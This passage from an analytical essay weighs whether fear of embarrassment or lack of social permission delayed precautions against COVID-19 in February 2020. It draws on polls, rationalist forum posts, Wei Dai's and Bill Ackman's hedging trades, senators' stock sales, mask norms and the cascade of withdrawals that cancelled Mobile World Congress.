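| 17 February | Falkovich sells stock and starts buying supplies | |
| 25–26 February | Forum users discuss when to cancel a workshop | The CDC's warning; San Francisco declares an emergency; Canada's health minister advises people to store food and medicine |
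| 27 February | "Seeing the Smoke" | |
| 29 February–9 March | Posts about the virus multiply | Shoppers empty shelves; Washington State, California and then Ohio declare emergencies |

Falkovich wrote as though hardly anyone else was telling people to prepare, but the American warning had come two days earlier and the Canadian one a day earlier. The discussion about the workshop is more damaging, because people who had supposedly learned to act without permission were advising each other to wait for an official cue. It concerned an organisation that teaches rationality, and the most popular answer was to cancel once officials had confirmed that the virus was spreading in the United States and had begun to close schools.

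The newspaper evidence is sound, but the coverage was mixed. McNeil (2020) reported in *Wuhan coronavirus looks increasingly like a pandemic, experts say* that many of the world's leading infectious disease experts thought a pandemic likely. KFF's *Despite Coronavirus Outbreak Increasingly Looking Pandemic, Control Possible, U.N. Expert Says* dates his article to 2 February and lists it next to an interview in which a senior WHO official said it was not too late to stop the virus. Anthony Fauci, then director of the US infectious disease institute, was almost certain there would be a pandemic. "But will it be catastrophic? I don't know," he said, according to KFF Health News' *As Coronavirus Cases Rise In China* (2020).

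At about the same time, another *New York Times* article, which the Liberian newspaper The New Dawn reprinted as *The Coronavirus*, called seasonal flu the more immediate threat for most people outside China. A rationalist who later reviewed the *Times*'s coverage from the first week of February found 85 articles that mentioned the virus, and judged that only two gave readers much help in seeing what was coming. A determined reader could have found a clear warning on 2 February, but most readers probably saw one of the other 83 articles.

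Ohio declared its emergency on 9 March, not on 29 February as the critic says. The governor signed the State of Ohio's *Executive Order 2020-01D* (2020) on the day the health department's tests confirmed three cases in the state. The critic may have confused Ohio with Washington, whose governor declared an emergency on 29 February, as the State of Washington's *Proclamation by the Governor Amending Proclamations 20-05 and 20-06* (2020) records. The mistake makes Ohio look nine days quicker than it was. But on the whole Ohio's record helps the critic's case, because the order also lists what the health department had done out of public view. It made the disease reportable on 23 January, trained more than 140 people for a possible call centre on 3 February, and rehearsed a pandemic with other agencies on 13 February, four days before Falkovich started buying beans.

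### Worry in the polls

The critic's use of the polls is less convincing. Ipsos' *Majority of Canadians (87%) Aware of the Coronavirus* (2020) reports a late-January poll of 1,402 Canadians, in which 49% saw a threat to the world, 30% to Canada, 24% to their own province and 16% to themselves or their family. Ipsos interpreted this to mean that most people didn't yet see a major threat. Similarly, according to PBS NewsHour's *Most Americans think novel coronavirus is a real threat, poll says*, 56% of Americans were concerned about the virus spreading in the United States, while 55% were not too concerned about their own communities. These people believed in the danger but expected it to affect somebody else, so they had no reason to stock up on food.

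By mid-February, there was a wide gap between worry and action. Muñana, Hamel and colleagues (2020), in *The Public's Awareness Of and Concerns About Coronavirus*, polled Americans from 13 to 18 February. They found that 55% were very or somewhat concerned about a widespread outbreak in the country and 43% about illness in the family, but only 19% had changed travel plans or had bought or worn a mask. At first sight, this is just what pluralistic ignorance would produce. The breakdown by group is stranger, because the more worried groups had hardly done more:

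| Group | Concerned about illness in the family | Had taken either action |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 34% | 19% |
| Aged 65 and over | 54% | 18% |
| Good health or better | 39% | 18% |
| Fair or poor health | 60% | 21% |
| Men | 39% | 13% |
| Women | 47% | 24% |

Apart from the difference between men and women, worry is a poor guide to who acted. Lack of social permission could explain this, but so could other things. A retired person may have had no trip to cancel, experts were advising that most healthy people didn't need masks, and the poll didn't ask about stocking up on food. Also, 69% thought the government was doing enough, which is a reason to leave the matter to officials.

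Much of the worry was also mild. In a poll from the same week, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu scarier than coronavirus for Americans, February poll finds*, 22% of respondents were extremely or very worried about catching the coronavirus, and another 23% were only somewhat worried. About as many, 23%, were extremely or very worried about flu.

In early February, seven in ten Canadians thought the danger of an outbreak in Canada was largely overblown, yet half were taking extra precautions, such as washing their hands more or avoiding public places, according to the Angus Reid Institute's *Half of Canadians taking extra precautions as coronavirus continues to spread*. At least a fifth of Canadians were therefore taking precautions against a threat they considered largely overblown. The cost explanation predicts this, because washing one's hands takes almost no effort.

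In the mid-February poll, 9% of American adults had bought or worn a mask because of the outbreak. That is more than 20 million people, enough to empty the mask shelves at many pharmacies, so empty shelves don't show that most people were ahead of the rationalists.

### Readier to act?

Defenders of the community replied that the critic had searched too narrowly and missed the 26 January forecast, other comments from the same week and an early February podcast on the virus. They also complained that the critic quoted alarmed newspaper articles and skipped the calm ones. The critic answered that any large group contains a few people who worry early. A fair test would compare rationalists with other educated people who spend a lot of time online, but nobody had polled the rationalists at the time. Some people outside the community also worried early. Schultz (2020), in *Wuhan Coronavirus/2019-nCoV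 Update*, was posting about the outbreak on a blog about virtual worlds by 4 February, and could see from the visitor numbers that readers were already tired of the subject.

Some defenders claimed only that rationalists were unusually ready to act on a small chance of disaster, not that they were the first to know. As evidence they offered their own memories and a few cases, such as Wei Dai, a member who made a large profit by betting against the stock market. The critic objected that people tend to report the bets they win.

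Members of the rationalists' forum had already argued about much of this in 2020. In a thread that spring, one user counted six posts about the virus up to 20 February, about one a day over the next week, and four or five a day after the 27th. The user concluded that most members had been waiting for somebody else to tell them about the catastrophe, and that the forum had lagged behind the stock market by about a week.

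Others replied that posts measure talk rather than preparation. One member had stocked up early and alarmed a friend in person but posted nothing, assuming others could draw the same conclusion from public facts. If many people reasoned this way, a worried group would have looked calm from outside even if nobody was embarrassed to speak up. A hospital worker in Australia had found that the forum was two or three days ahead of the hospital's managers. That lead was short but not negligible, since cases that double every five days grow by about half in three.

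The dated record supports a modest version of the claim. Some rationalists and effective altruists took the danger seriously in January and were buying supplies by mid-February, when most Americans had taken no precautions that showed up in polls. But they were later than Taiwan's officials and no earlier than the experts in the newspapers, and the users of their forum as a whole became alarmed in the same week as the CDC. That April, a doctor in the effective altruism movement who worked on biological risks said that members had seen the danger before most non-experts, but that much of their discussion was careless and overconfident.

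### Fear of ridicule

Some people said outright that they had lacked permission. On 30 March, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson apologised in *On "armchair epidemiology"*. A friend had emailed him on 4 February to ask what precautions to take. He replied two minutes later that ordinary flu was a much greater risk, though the virus was worth watching. By the end of March, both of the friend's parents had COVID-19. Aaronson called himself "too fearful of embarrassment to serve as a reliable early warning system" and wrote that fear of the jeers of enlightened people had kept him from warning his friends properly.

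Aaronson's own dates don't quite fit this explanation. The email was the first thing that had made him think about the virus, so on 4 February he had no alarm to suppress. By mid-to-late February, his friends had persuaded him that millions might die, and he said so on Facebook, where anyone could have mocked him for it. It took him a few more weeks to feel the urgency of what he already believed. Fear of ridicule may have affected him earlier, by influencing whom he listened to. He had always taken his cues from mainstream, balanced authorities in subjects outside his own, and many of them were reassuring in early February.

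A reader's comment under the apology is better evidence. At a faculty lunch in mid-February, the reader had supported cancelling the American Physical Society's March meeting. Several colleagues laughed, and the head of the department called the idea "fear-mongering" in front of everyone. The reader's embarrassment came from a superior's rebuke rather than a private worry about what others might think.

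Another reader had asked friends on 9 March to guess how many Americans would die of the virus in 2020. The reader reasoned that everybody would catch it and 1% would die, which gave three million. That sounded so crazy that the reader posted a guess of 30,000 instead, and admitted in the same post to chickening out. Some reduction was sensible, since epidemics don't infect everybody, but that doesn't justify a hundredfold cut. The reader had also felt, without any good reason, that somebody would come to the rescue.

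Most of these confessions date from late March, when having worried early reflected well on people. Some may be inaccurate, because it is more flattering to remember being right but timid than to remember not having thought about the virus at all.

### Ten per cent

In Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (14 April 2020), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger close to the rationalists, argued that hardly anyone could have predicted the pandemic, but that this did not excuse the failure to prepare. He did not attribute that failure to fear. On 20 February, a panel of forecasters with excellent track records had given only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later, and the total did pass 200,000. Alexander gave himself a B-minus. He had begun to prepare half-heartedly in mid-February and advised his readers to prepare in early March, but he had never publicly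 predicted a disaster.

He thought people responded badly to a modest probability. He compared this with a survey he had once run about cryonics, the freezing of brains in the hope of reviving them later. Frequent users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid to be frozen, gave it a 12% chance of working. A control group with no interest in signing up gave it 15%. The groups' estimates were similar, but the forum users were more willing to act on a small chance.

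Alexander thought most journalists and officials had behaved as if the virus would cause no disaster because they had no proof that it would. If they had thought a disaster even 10% likely, an honest headline would have given those odds for a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands and keep people at home for months. His example of good coverage was the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and then told readers to buy supplies. Her advice was right even though she had misjudged the likely outcome.

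This explanation is a serious alternative to the permission account. Someone who ignores every danger until it is proven will skip hidden precautions as readily as visible ones, and a neighbour's example won't change their mind unless it seems to prove the danger is real. In the mid-February poll, the more worried groups had taken hardly any more precautions than the rest, which fits this explanation about as well as it fits embarrassment. This explanation also suggests a different remedy, because such a person needs to learn to weigh the trouble of a precaution against the probability of needing it.

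But Alexander is too quick to extend the argument from household stockpiling to quarantine and social distancing, which he thought worthwhile at a 10 or 20% chance of averting catastrophe. At 10%, that holds only if the harm averted is more than ten times the cost, and he didn't show that it was. Suppose a disaster arrives once in every ten scares. A household that loses $20 on uneaten food each time spends $200 to save $2,000. A city that closes at a cost of $10 billion each time spends $100 billion, which is worthwhile if the one useful closure averts $200 billion of harm but not if it averts $16 billion.

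Warnings are easy to forget when the predicted disaster doesn't happen. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom Alexander praises for urging people in February 2020 to prepare, gave a similar warning about Ebola and quoted a CDC projection of a million cases within months, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this as a failure, partly because warnings like hers may have helped to contain the virus, and partly because she had said only that a disaster was possible. Both points are reasonable, but a disaster can count in favour of a warning only if some other outcome could count against it. Only forecasters who state probabilities and keep a record of them over many scares can earn credit for being right.

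In a related objection under Aaronson's apology, a reader named David Karger said that one can always find somebody whose random guess came true. Suppose 200 bloggers each warn once about a different disaster, and each disaster has a 2% chance of happening. On average, four of them will be right and have a perfect record, and people will go back and read those four. The January forecaster said in 2021 that his forecast was the only public warning of impending doom he had ever issued.

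## Stock trades and face masks: precautions others cannot see and precautions they can

Someone who wore a face mask on a Western street in February 2020 could expect stares, while an investor could bet against the stock market from home without risking embarrassment. If fear of looking foolish was the main reason people held back, investors should have reacted to the virus well before people in the same countries wore masks.

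| Precaution | Who could see it | When it became common |
|---|---|---|
| Buying masks in parts of North America | The shop's staff | Late January |
| Selling American shares | Nobody, if the seller was a private investor | From 24 February |
| Wearing a mask in the Czech Republic | Everyone | Mid-March |
| Wearing a mask in the United States | Everyone | April |

Investors sold stocks before most Westerners wore masks, as we would expect if people were waiting for social permission to take visible precautions. But some shops had run out of masks about four weeks before the sell-off, and investors mostly waited until the virus was spreading in Italy, even though they could have sold quietly at any time.

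### What investors sold, and when

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at a record high on 19 February and had lost 34% by 23 March. *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020) tracked companies in an index covering about 98% of the American share market. The average company lost 38.8% of its value between 2 January and 20 March. Effectively all of that loss came on or after 24 February, the first trading day after Italy closed off its northern towns.

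Investors had already been reacting to the virus before then. By 21 February, companies that did business with China had returned 2.27% less than comparable companies that didn't. Energy companies had also done badly. But consumer services, which includes hotels and restaurants, had done about as well as the market. After 24 February the sector was among the biggest losers, while food retailers were among the biggest winners.

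This pattern suggests that investors expected a problem with Chinese trade but not an epidemic at home. Anyone who feared an American epidemic could have sold hotel shares and bought supermarket shares in early February without telling anyone. If many had done so, their prices would have moved apart, but they didn't until the last week of the month.

Some investors may have reacted to the virus before Chinese officials confirmed that it spread between people. In an early summary of their work, Ramelli and Wagner reported that shares of companies relying on Chinese suppliers had done worse than others by 21 February, and that about half of this gap had appeared in the first part of January, before the confirmation. But the January effect is small in the published version, and other news about trade between the United States and China came out in the same weeks, so it is weak evidence of foresight.

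Company managers started talking about the virus around the time it became front-page news. United Airlines was the first American company to discuss it on a call with investors, on 22 January. About 30% of earnings calls mentioned it by late February, and almost all did by the second week of March.

### Wei Dai's put options

Wei Dai, the rationalist who profited from the crash, made his bet on 10 February, a week before Falkovich sold any shares. He put about a tenth of his investments into put options on the S&P 500 and described the trade on the rationalists' forum, in its *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020). A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike. If K is the strike and I is the level of the index when the option expires, the option pays

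max(K − I, 0).

Dai's options had a strike price of 3,000 and expired on 17 April. The index stood at about 3,380 in mid-February, so it had to fall by more than 11% for the options to pay anything at expiry. He would have lost his whole stake if the index had been at 3,001 that day, while each option would have paid 763 points if it had been at its March low of 2,237.

The options first lost 40% of their value because the market kept rising, which Dai said confused him. By the end of the month they had made large gains, and at one point in March they were up 2,600%. A second set, with a lower strike, was up 5,200%. Dai then held on too long because he underestimated how quickly the American government and central bank would prop up the market, but he still finished with about ten times his stake.

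When the options were worth eight times what he had paid, Dai concluded that market prices on 10 February must have implied less than a one in eight chance of things getting that bad. His reasoning is roughly right. If we treat an option's price as the average of what it might later be worth, weighted by probability, then a chance p of it being worth eight times today's price alone adds 8p times that price to the average. The average equals the price, so p can't be more than 1/8.

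Dai called this the final nail in the coffin, at least for him, of the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all public information. That seems too strong, because events with a one in eight chance happen often. If Dai had privately put the chance at one in two, the crash was four times as likely by his estimate as by the market's, which is decent evidence for his view but far from proof. One in eight is also higher than the 3% chance that a panel of expert forecasters gave on 20 February to a large rise in cases, although the two questions differ and one in eight is only an upper limit.

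Dai acknowledged that he had been lucky. He hadn't known that options were unusually cheap when he bought them, or foreseen that Russia and Saudi Arabia would fall out over oil production in March and that the United States would have so much trouble with its tests. He had also lived in China, and his father was born in Wuhan, so he may have followed the news more closely than most investors.

Talking about the profit was embarrassing in a way that buying the options had not been. On 24 March he added a note to the thread, in case it went viral and people thought he cared more about money than lives. He explained that on 8 February he had collected ideas for preventing or limiting the pandemic, which he then sent to people who worked on preparedness.

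### Bill Ackman's hedge

Bill Ackman, who runs the New York investment firm Pershing Square, wanted to keep his shares and protect himself against a crash, so he bought credit default swaps, a kind of insurance on debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower fails to repay. Ackman's swaps covered whole groups of American and European companies. According to his letter in GuruFocus' *Bill Ackman's Pershing Square Releases Another Letter to Investors* (2020), the fee for the safer companies was near its lowest ever, at about 0.5% of the insured debt, so insuring $1 billion cost about $5 million a year.

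The buyer can profit even if no company defaults. By 12 March, the going fee had risen to about 140 basis points. Someone who had locked in 50 basis points was saving 0.9% a year, or about $45 million on each $1 billion over a typical five-year contract. The buyer can sell the contract and collect most of that at once.

Pershing Square (2020) reported that it had paid $27 million in premiums and commissions and received $2.6 billion, nearly 100 times as much. Dividing the cost by the pay-off gives a break-even probability of about 1%. This makes the bet look a little better than it was, because the $27 million bought only about a month of cover. If markets had taken a year to react to the virus, the fees would have been roughly $300 million and the break-even probability about 12%. Even then, anyone who thought a pandemic fairly likely should have been glad to take the bet.

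The dates of Ackman's trades only weakly support the common claim that he saw the crash coming. His firm announced on 3 March that it had bought the hedges in the previous ten days, so it began at about the time Italy closed its first towns, after American shares had peaked. He wrote afterwards that he had been extremely alarmed since earlier in the year. Part of his skill was noticing that insurance on debt was still cheap after shares had started to fall.

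On 12 March, Bill Ackman began to sell the credit default swaps he had bought as a hedge, and he put nearly all the proceeds into shares. On 18 March, he called on television for a 30-day national shutdown, and some people accused him of frightening the market for profit. He replied that he had already sold more than half of the swaps and had told viewers he was buying shares.

### The people who get remembered

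Stories about Dai and Ackman make the crash look easier to foresee than it was, because investors who bet on a crash that doesn't come rarely become famous. If the market's odds of one in eight were fair, seven out of eight people who made bets like Dai's would lose, and few of them would write about it.

Some of the winners had not foreseen the epidemic. According to *How to Hedge a Coronavirus* (Jakab, 2020), Universa, a fund that specialises in protection against crashes, made huge gains in February without any view on the epidemic. Another fund, Saba, returned about 17% that month. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that Saba had bought put options on the owner of Victoria's Secret several months earlier, before anybody had heard of the virus, and that these produced part of its profit.

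Dymon Asia Capital, a Singaporean firm, is a better example of foresight. It studied Google searches, flights, road traffic in China and test kits, then bet against American and Chinese shares. Its main fund gained 40%, as Mohamed reports in *A hedge fund made a 40% gain by calling the coronavirus sell-off*. Singapore had been through SARS, so Dymon's managers, like Dai, had some reason to pay attention early.

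Betting against the market too early could also be ruinous. Jakab imagines an investor who knew in early December that a virus in Wuhan might cause a pandemic, and who bet against the Nasdaq, an index heavy in technology companies. The bet would have been disastrous because the index kept climbing until February. A secret bet spared the investor embarrassment but was risky, so a worried person could sensibly have chosen to stock up on rice instead.

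### The senators who sold

Richard Burr, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, sold shares while publicly reassuring Americans about COVID-19. Health officials briefed senators behind closed doors on 24 January. On 7 February, Burr co-wrote an article assuring Americans that their country was better prepared than ever for threats like the coronavirus. Six days later he sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.7 million. On 27 February he told guests at a private lunch that the virus spread much more aggressively than anything in recent history.

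Burr said he had relied only on public news reports, particularly a business channel's coverage from Asia. The Justice Department also looked into trades by Kelly Loeffler, James Inhofe and Dianne Feinstein, who said advisers or a spouse had made them. It dropped those three inquiries in May 2020 and told Burr in January 2021 that it would not charge him. The Securities and Exchange Commission closed its inquiry into Burr two years later without taking action.

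Burr's trades showed more alarm than his public words, as the permission account predicts of a worried person. But as a senator from the president's party, he had stronger reasons to sound calm than a fear of looking silly. The inquiries never established whether the briefings had influenced him. If his own explanation is true, anyone following the television news could have reached the same conclusion by 13 February.

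### Why the market peaked so late

One possible reason for the late peak is that most investors didn't expect a pandemic to reach rich countries. Another is that fund managers expected one but were afraid to act alone.

Bank of America publishes only the totals from its survey of fund managers, so a manager could admit to being afraid without any client finding out. The bank polled 194 managers between 6 and 13 February. Sharecast's *Coronavirus replaces trade war as risk for equities, BofA says* reports that 21% named the virus as the biggest risk to markets, behind the American presidential election (26%) and a fall in bond prices (22%). The managers had become much gloomier about China's growth. But they expected American shares to rise a little further, and their cash holdings had fallen to 4%, the lowest since March 2013, according to Bloomberg News' *Bank of America finds fund managers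 slashing growth outlook on virus woes* (2020). ThinkAdvisor's *Fund Managers' Bullishness Tapers Off in February* (2020) reports that they had also raised their holdings of American shares to the highest level since September 2018.

The managers' private answers therefore matched what they did with their money. The low price of insurance also suggests that not many investors were secretly afraid. If many had been, they would have bid up the put options and credit default swaps that Dai and Ackman found so cheap.

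Google searches are free and even more private than trades. Ramelli and Wagner found that worldwide searches for "coronavirus" rose sharply after 20 January, peaked at the end of the month and then fell somewhat until the last week of February. If people had been hiding a growing worry, they would probably have kept looking the virus up.

Memory of SARS increased these private searches. *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020) compared searches in late January across 178 countries and territories, excluding mainland China. Searches for "SARS" were twice as common in the 28 places that had had cases in 2003 as in the other 150, and people there also searched significantly more for "coronavirus". The pattern held when the researchers excluded Asia, so closeness to China can't be the whole explanation.

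*What Do We Learn from SARS-CoV-1 to SARS-CoV-2* (2020) found that stock markets in countries with experience of SARS also reacted faster and more strongly in late January, and that the difference lasted until the outbreaks in South Korea and Italy. Traders in Hong Kong and New York had much the same public information and could both sell without anyone noticing, so they seem to have differed in how seriously they took the news.

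Investors in New York had some reason to be calm in mid-February. *Covid-19 and SARS*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, shows that Chinese shares fell behind the world market much faster than they had during SARS, but began to catch up after ten trading days. An investor who judged the epidemic by Chinese share prices could have concluded that China was getting it under control.

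A high share price also doesn't mean that investors expected few deaths. A company's value depends on its profits over decades, and one bad year removes only a small part of them. American shares were back at their February level by August 2020, in the middle of the pandemic. In Pershing Square Holdings' *Letter to Shareholders* (2020), published that month, Ackman wrote that nearly all his companies had suffered no permanent loss of value from the virus. In February, someone could have expected a pandemic and kept their shares for this reason, although few of those who sold in March seem to have taken such a long view.

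Stock prices can also fail to reflect investors' worry even when nobody is embarrassed to act on it. If enough investors trust the market over their own judgment, as most of those who answered Yudkowsky's question did, each takes the steady price as a sign that better-informed people are calm, and the price stays steady because none of them sells. This is pluralistic ignorance sustained by modesty. Trusting the market is usually sensible, and Dai had kept all his savings in index funds until that February.

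### The fear of being wrong alone

A fund manager's trades are less private than Dai's because clients see the results. A manager who sells everything in expectation of a crash may lose clients if the crash doesn't come. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that a manager who cares about reputation can do well by copying others and ignoring good private information.

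An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose half of all managers are able and the other half are guessing. Able managers all read the evidence in the same way and are right 80% of the time, while those who guess are right 50% of the time. A client can't tell which kind a manager is, and assumes that everyone acts on their honest opinion. One manager, Ann, has stayed fully invested. Her colleague Ben must decide whether to do the same. After the event, the client works out the chance that Ben is able:

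| Ben's choice | If the market crashes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stays invested, like Ann | 46% | 65% |
| Sells, alone | 53% | 13% |

Ben's reputation falls only from 50% to 46% when both managers are wrong, because the client reasons that able people sometimes misread the evidence together, but it falls to 13% when Ben alone is wrong. Being right alone raises it by only three points. If Ben cares only about his reputation, he should sell only if he is at least 88% sure of a crash.

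In this example, agreement looks good because able managers see the same thing. Scharfstein and Stein's argument in *Herd Behavior and Investment* seemed to depend on this too, but Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a comment on the paper that herding can nearly always happen in its model without that assumption.

The argument amounts to a professional version of social permission. In the break-even formula (C + S)/L, S would stand for lost clients instead of embarrassment, and it could be far larger than what anyone would pay to hide a bag of rice. There are signs that the fear of losing clients mattered. Institutions such as pension and investment funds own about 75% of American shares, according to Benefits Canada, so people who answer to somebody else control most of the money. Neither Dai nor Ackman had much to fear from clients. Dai was betting his own savings. Investors in Ackman's main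 fund can sell their shares to other people but can't withdraw money, and by August 2020 he and his colleagues owned about a quarter of the fund.

But most of the evidence counts against career fears as the main cause. Such fears can explain why a frightened manager stayed invested, but not why managers told a confidential survey that they were optimistic. A frightened manager could also have moved from hotel shares into supermarket shares while staying fully invested, and few clients would have noticed. If many had done this, the shares that institutions favoured should have held up relatively well. Glossner, Matos and colleagues (2021), in *Do institutional investors stabilize equity markets in crisis periods?*, found that these shares did worse than others, especially when clients were withdrawing their money. Forced selling could account for some of that, but the finding doesn't support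 the idea that managers had prepared in secret.

So the late peak mostly reflects what investors believed. Fear of being the only ones who were wrong probably kept a few worried professionals from selling, and may have made others less keen to look into the question.

### Masks, and the official advice against them

On 29 February the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not protect the general public from the coronavirus, and that if health workers couldn't get them, everybody would be at risk. The two claims can be reconciled, because a nurse who treats infected patients all day has more to gain from a mask than a shopper does. But together they made it easy to suspect that officials were playing down the benefits of masks to protect the supply.

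Doubts about masks were reasonable at the time, because randomised trials outside hospitals had mostly found no clear benefit against flu. On 3 April, the CDC changed its advice and recommended cloth face coverings in public, citing new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. WHO made a similar change in June.

Most Westerners who went without a mask in February were therefore following health officials' advice. Some who wanted a mask couldn't find one in the shops. People in most American towns also did not yet have much reason to wear one in the street, since the country still had very few known cases. Different beliefs, short supply and low immediate risk would have kept people from wearing masks even if nobody had felt embarrassed to do so.

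The best way to isolate embarrassment would be to compare buying masks with wearing them. Someone who has a box of masks at home has already paid for it and evidently thinks masks do some good. If that person has reason to think the virus is circulating nearby and still goes out without a mask, embarrassment is a good explanation, along with discomfort. The American poll from mid-February doesn't allow this comparison, because it counted people who had bought a mask together with those who had worn one.

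Later survey evidence shows that some people were embarrassed to wear masks. In spring 2020, Valerio Capraro and Hélène Barcelo surveyed about 2,500 people in the United States. Men were more likely than women to agree that wearing a face covering was shameful, uncool or a sign of weakness, and this partly explained why fewer men intended to wear one. But men were also less likely to believe that the virus would seriously affect them, which also explained part of the difference. Where masks were compulsory, the difference between men's and women's intentions almost disappeared.

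This may help explain why women in the February poll were only slightly more worried than men but much more likely to have taken precautions. Men's embarrassment would produce such a gap, but so would other differences, such as who does a household's shopping.

For people of Asian descent, wearing a mask could be dangerous. In early February, a bystander filmed a man attacking a woman in a face mask at a subway station in New York's Chinatown and calling her diseased. Many people from East Asia had grown up seeing masks as good manners, and some had relatives abroad urging them to wear one. In a Western city, they had to weigh that advice against the risk of abuse from strangers. Hearing that other people were also worried about the virus would have done little to reduce that risk.

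### The Czech campaign

The Czech Republic went from almost no mask use to nearly universal use within about a week in mid-March. The government had declared a state of emergency on 12 March and restricted movement from the 16th, but it had too few masks even for hospitals. Volunteers sewed cloth masks at home and gave them away. Petr Ludwig, a Czech writer and speaker, promoted homemade masks in a video that spread widely, and well-known people posted pictures of themselves wearing them. From 19 March, the government required everyone to cover their nose and mouth in public.

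Granovetter's threshold model suits masks well because they are easy to see. Each new mask on a tram adds to the number that other passengers can count, so people may be slow to start wearing masks and then all do so within days.

The campaign's slogan, "My mask protects you, your mask protects me", also changed what a mask meant. People who may look timid wearing a mask to protect themselves look considerate wearing one to protect others, and soon the passengers without masks feel awkward. In the break-even formula, S became negative, as it had for South Korean officials after MERS.

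This is some of the best evidence that social permission can matter, but it is not a clean test. Ludwig argued in his video that masks worked, so it changed what people believed about masks as well as how acceptable it was to wear one. The sewing also solved the shortage. Without it, most Czechs would still have had no mask to wear, even if masks had become respectable. People were already frightened enough to accept limits on leaving home, and the legal order followed so quickly that nobody can say how far mask-wearing would have spread without it.

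## Firms that cancelled, sent staff home or stocked up before they were told to

Several large companies publicly took expensive precautions in the first half of February, while American share prices were still rising, and some did so despite health officials saying there was no need. If embarrassment had been the main obstacle, companies should have been slower to act than investors, because a company can't pull out of a trade fair in secret.

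### How Mobile World Congress emptied

Mobile World Congress, the mobile phone industry's main trade fair, draws more than 100,000 people to Barcelona. The 2020 fair was due to open on 24 February. The GSMA, the industry association that runs it, cancelled it on 12 February after a week in which one exhibitor after another withdrew.

| Date | Who withdrew |
|---|---|
| 5 February | LG, the South Korean electronics company |
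| 7 February | Ericsson, the Swedish maker of network equipment |
| 9 February | Amazon; the chipmaker Nvidia at about the same time |
| 10 February | Sony and the Japanese operator NTT Docomo, soon followed by Intel and the Chinese phone maker Vivo |
| 12 February | Samsung's networks business, Nokia, BT, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone; the GSMA then cancels |

The order on the last day comes from a numbered list kept by The Mobile Network (2020). Verdict also counts the Chinese company ZTE as leaving on 4 February. But according to the Bloomberg report in Slashdot's *No Handshakes at Global Wireless Conference as Virus Spreads* (2020), ZTE cancelled only its press conference, because of travel restrictions, and still planned to send a delegation.

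The first companies to withdraw from the Barcelona trade show did so as a precaution, without claiming that the city was dangerous. LG said most health experts advised against "needlessly" exposing hundreds of employees to international travel. Ericsson had carried out an internal risk assessment. It expected thousands of visitors a day in its hall and, Fortune (2020) reports, said it could not guarantee their safety "even if the risk is low". Ericsson could accept that harm was unlikely and still decide that attending was not worth the risk, partly because it had an inexpensive alternative. Its press release, Ericsson (2020), promised to show the same products at local events near its customers. Sony replaced its press conference with a video stream.

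To keep the fair going, the GSMA barred visitors from Hubei, the province around Wuhan, required anyone else who had been in China to prove they had been out of the country for two weeks, and advised people not to shake hands. After Ericsson left, the GSMA (2020) said the fair would go ahead but admitted that the departure might "have further impact".

On 12 February, Spanish health officials repeated that there was no reason to call the fair off, and Barcelona's mayor, Ada Colau, asked for calm. A WHO spokesman said there was no evidence of community spread outside China and that it was not asking anyone to cancel large gatherings. Rubio, Busvine and Rosemain (2020), who reported these statements for Reuters, also quote Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, who called it irresponsible to take the risk with so many international guests. The GSMA never said it agreed with him. In its statement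 that evening, it praised the "safe and healthy environment in Barcelona" and said it was cancelling because of global concern about the outbreak.

### What each exit did to the next company

Granovetter's threshold model fits this week well. Suppose a company would gain V from a full fair, and expects to lose h by sending its staff, counting travel, illness and possible claims from employees. Let x be the share of the fair's attraction that has already gone. The company's gain then falls to V(1 − x), because there are fewer people to meet. Its expected loss rises to h + kx, because once several competitors have called the trip unsafe, an employer whose staff fall ill will find it harder to explain why it sent them. The company leaves when x passes

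x* = (V − h)/(V + k).

With invented figures in millions of euros:

| Company | V | h | k | Leaves once this share has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can show its products elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| Has some business to lose | 2 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| Depends on the fair | 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Depends on the fair, and nobody would blame it for going | 4 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

The first company withdraws without waiting for any other. If it accounts for a quarter of the fair's appeal, its withdrawal brings the second company to its threshold, and so on up the table.

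Embarrassment can be part of k, because a company looks nervous if it leaves on the first day and reckless if it stays to the last. But the cascade would happen even with k at zero. The thresholds would then be 0%, 50% and 75%, and a fair would still empty if it lost enough well-known companies.

The drawing power of the exhibitors that withdrew mattered far more than their number. The Mobile Network's list of withdrawals had reached 44 names by the day the fair was cancelled. Two days earlier, the GSMA had said it still had 2,800 exhibitors, according to Tech Monitor (2020), so the withdrawal of fewer than 2% of exhibitors led to the fair's cancellation. Nokia, which had a stand of more than 3,000 square metres, withdrew at 11 on the morning of the cancellation, and The Mobile Network described its exit as one that many had been waiting for. BT, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone announced their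 withdrawals later that day.

The order in which companies withdrew from the Barcelona phone fair suggests that cost held them back more than a need for permission. Amazon, Nvidia and Intel, for which the fair was a sideline, withdrew early. The big European operators, whom equipment makers go there to meet, withdrew last, five days after Ericsson had made it respectable to leave. If embarrassment had been the main obstacle, more of them should have followed Ericsson at once. New evidence may also have played a part, because the recorded death toll in China roughly doubled between 6 and 12 February, from 563 to more than 1,100.

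The GSMA did need permission in a narrow contractual sense, because insurance for a cancelled event was unlikely to pay unless the authorities restricted public gatherings. A specialist at the insurance broker Marsh told Reuters that she could not see insurers paying where businesses made their own commercial decision. Spanish officials made it more expensive to cancel by insisting that the fair was safe. Huawei, the Chinese network company, kept to its plans to the end. It had told staff at risk to isolate in advance and had brought in replacements from other countries.

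The fair would have opened three days after Italy began to close its northern towns.

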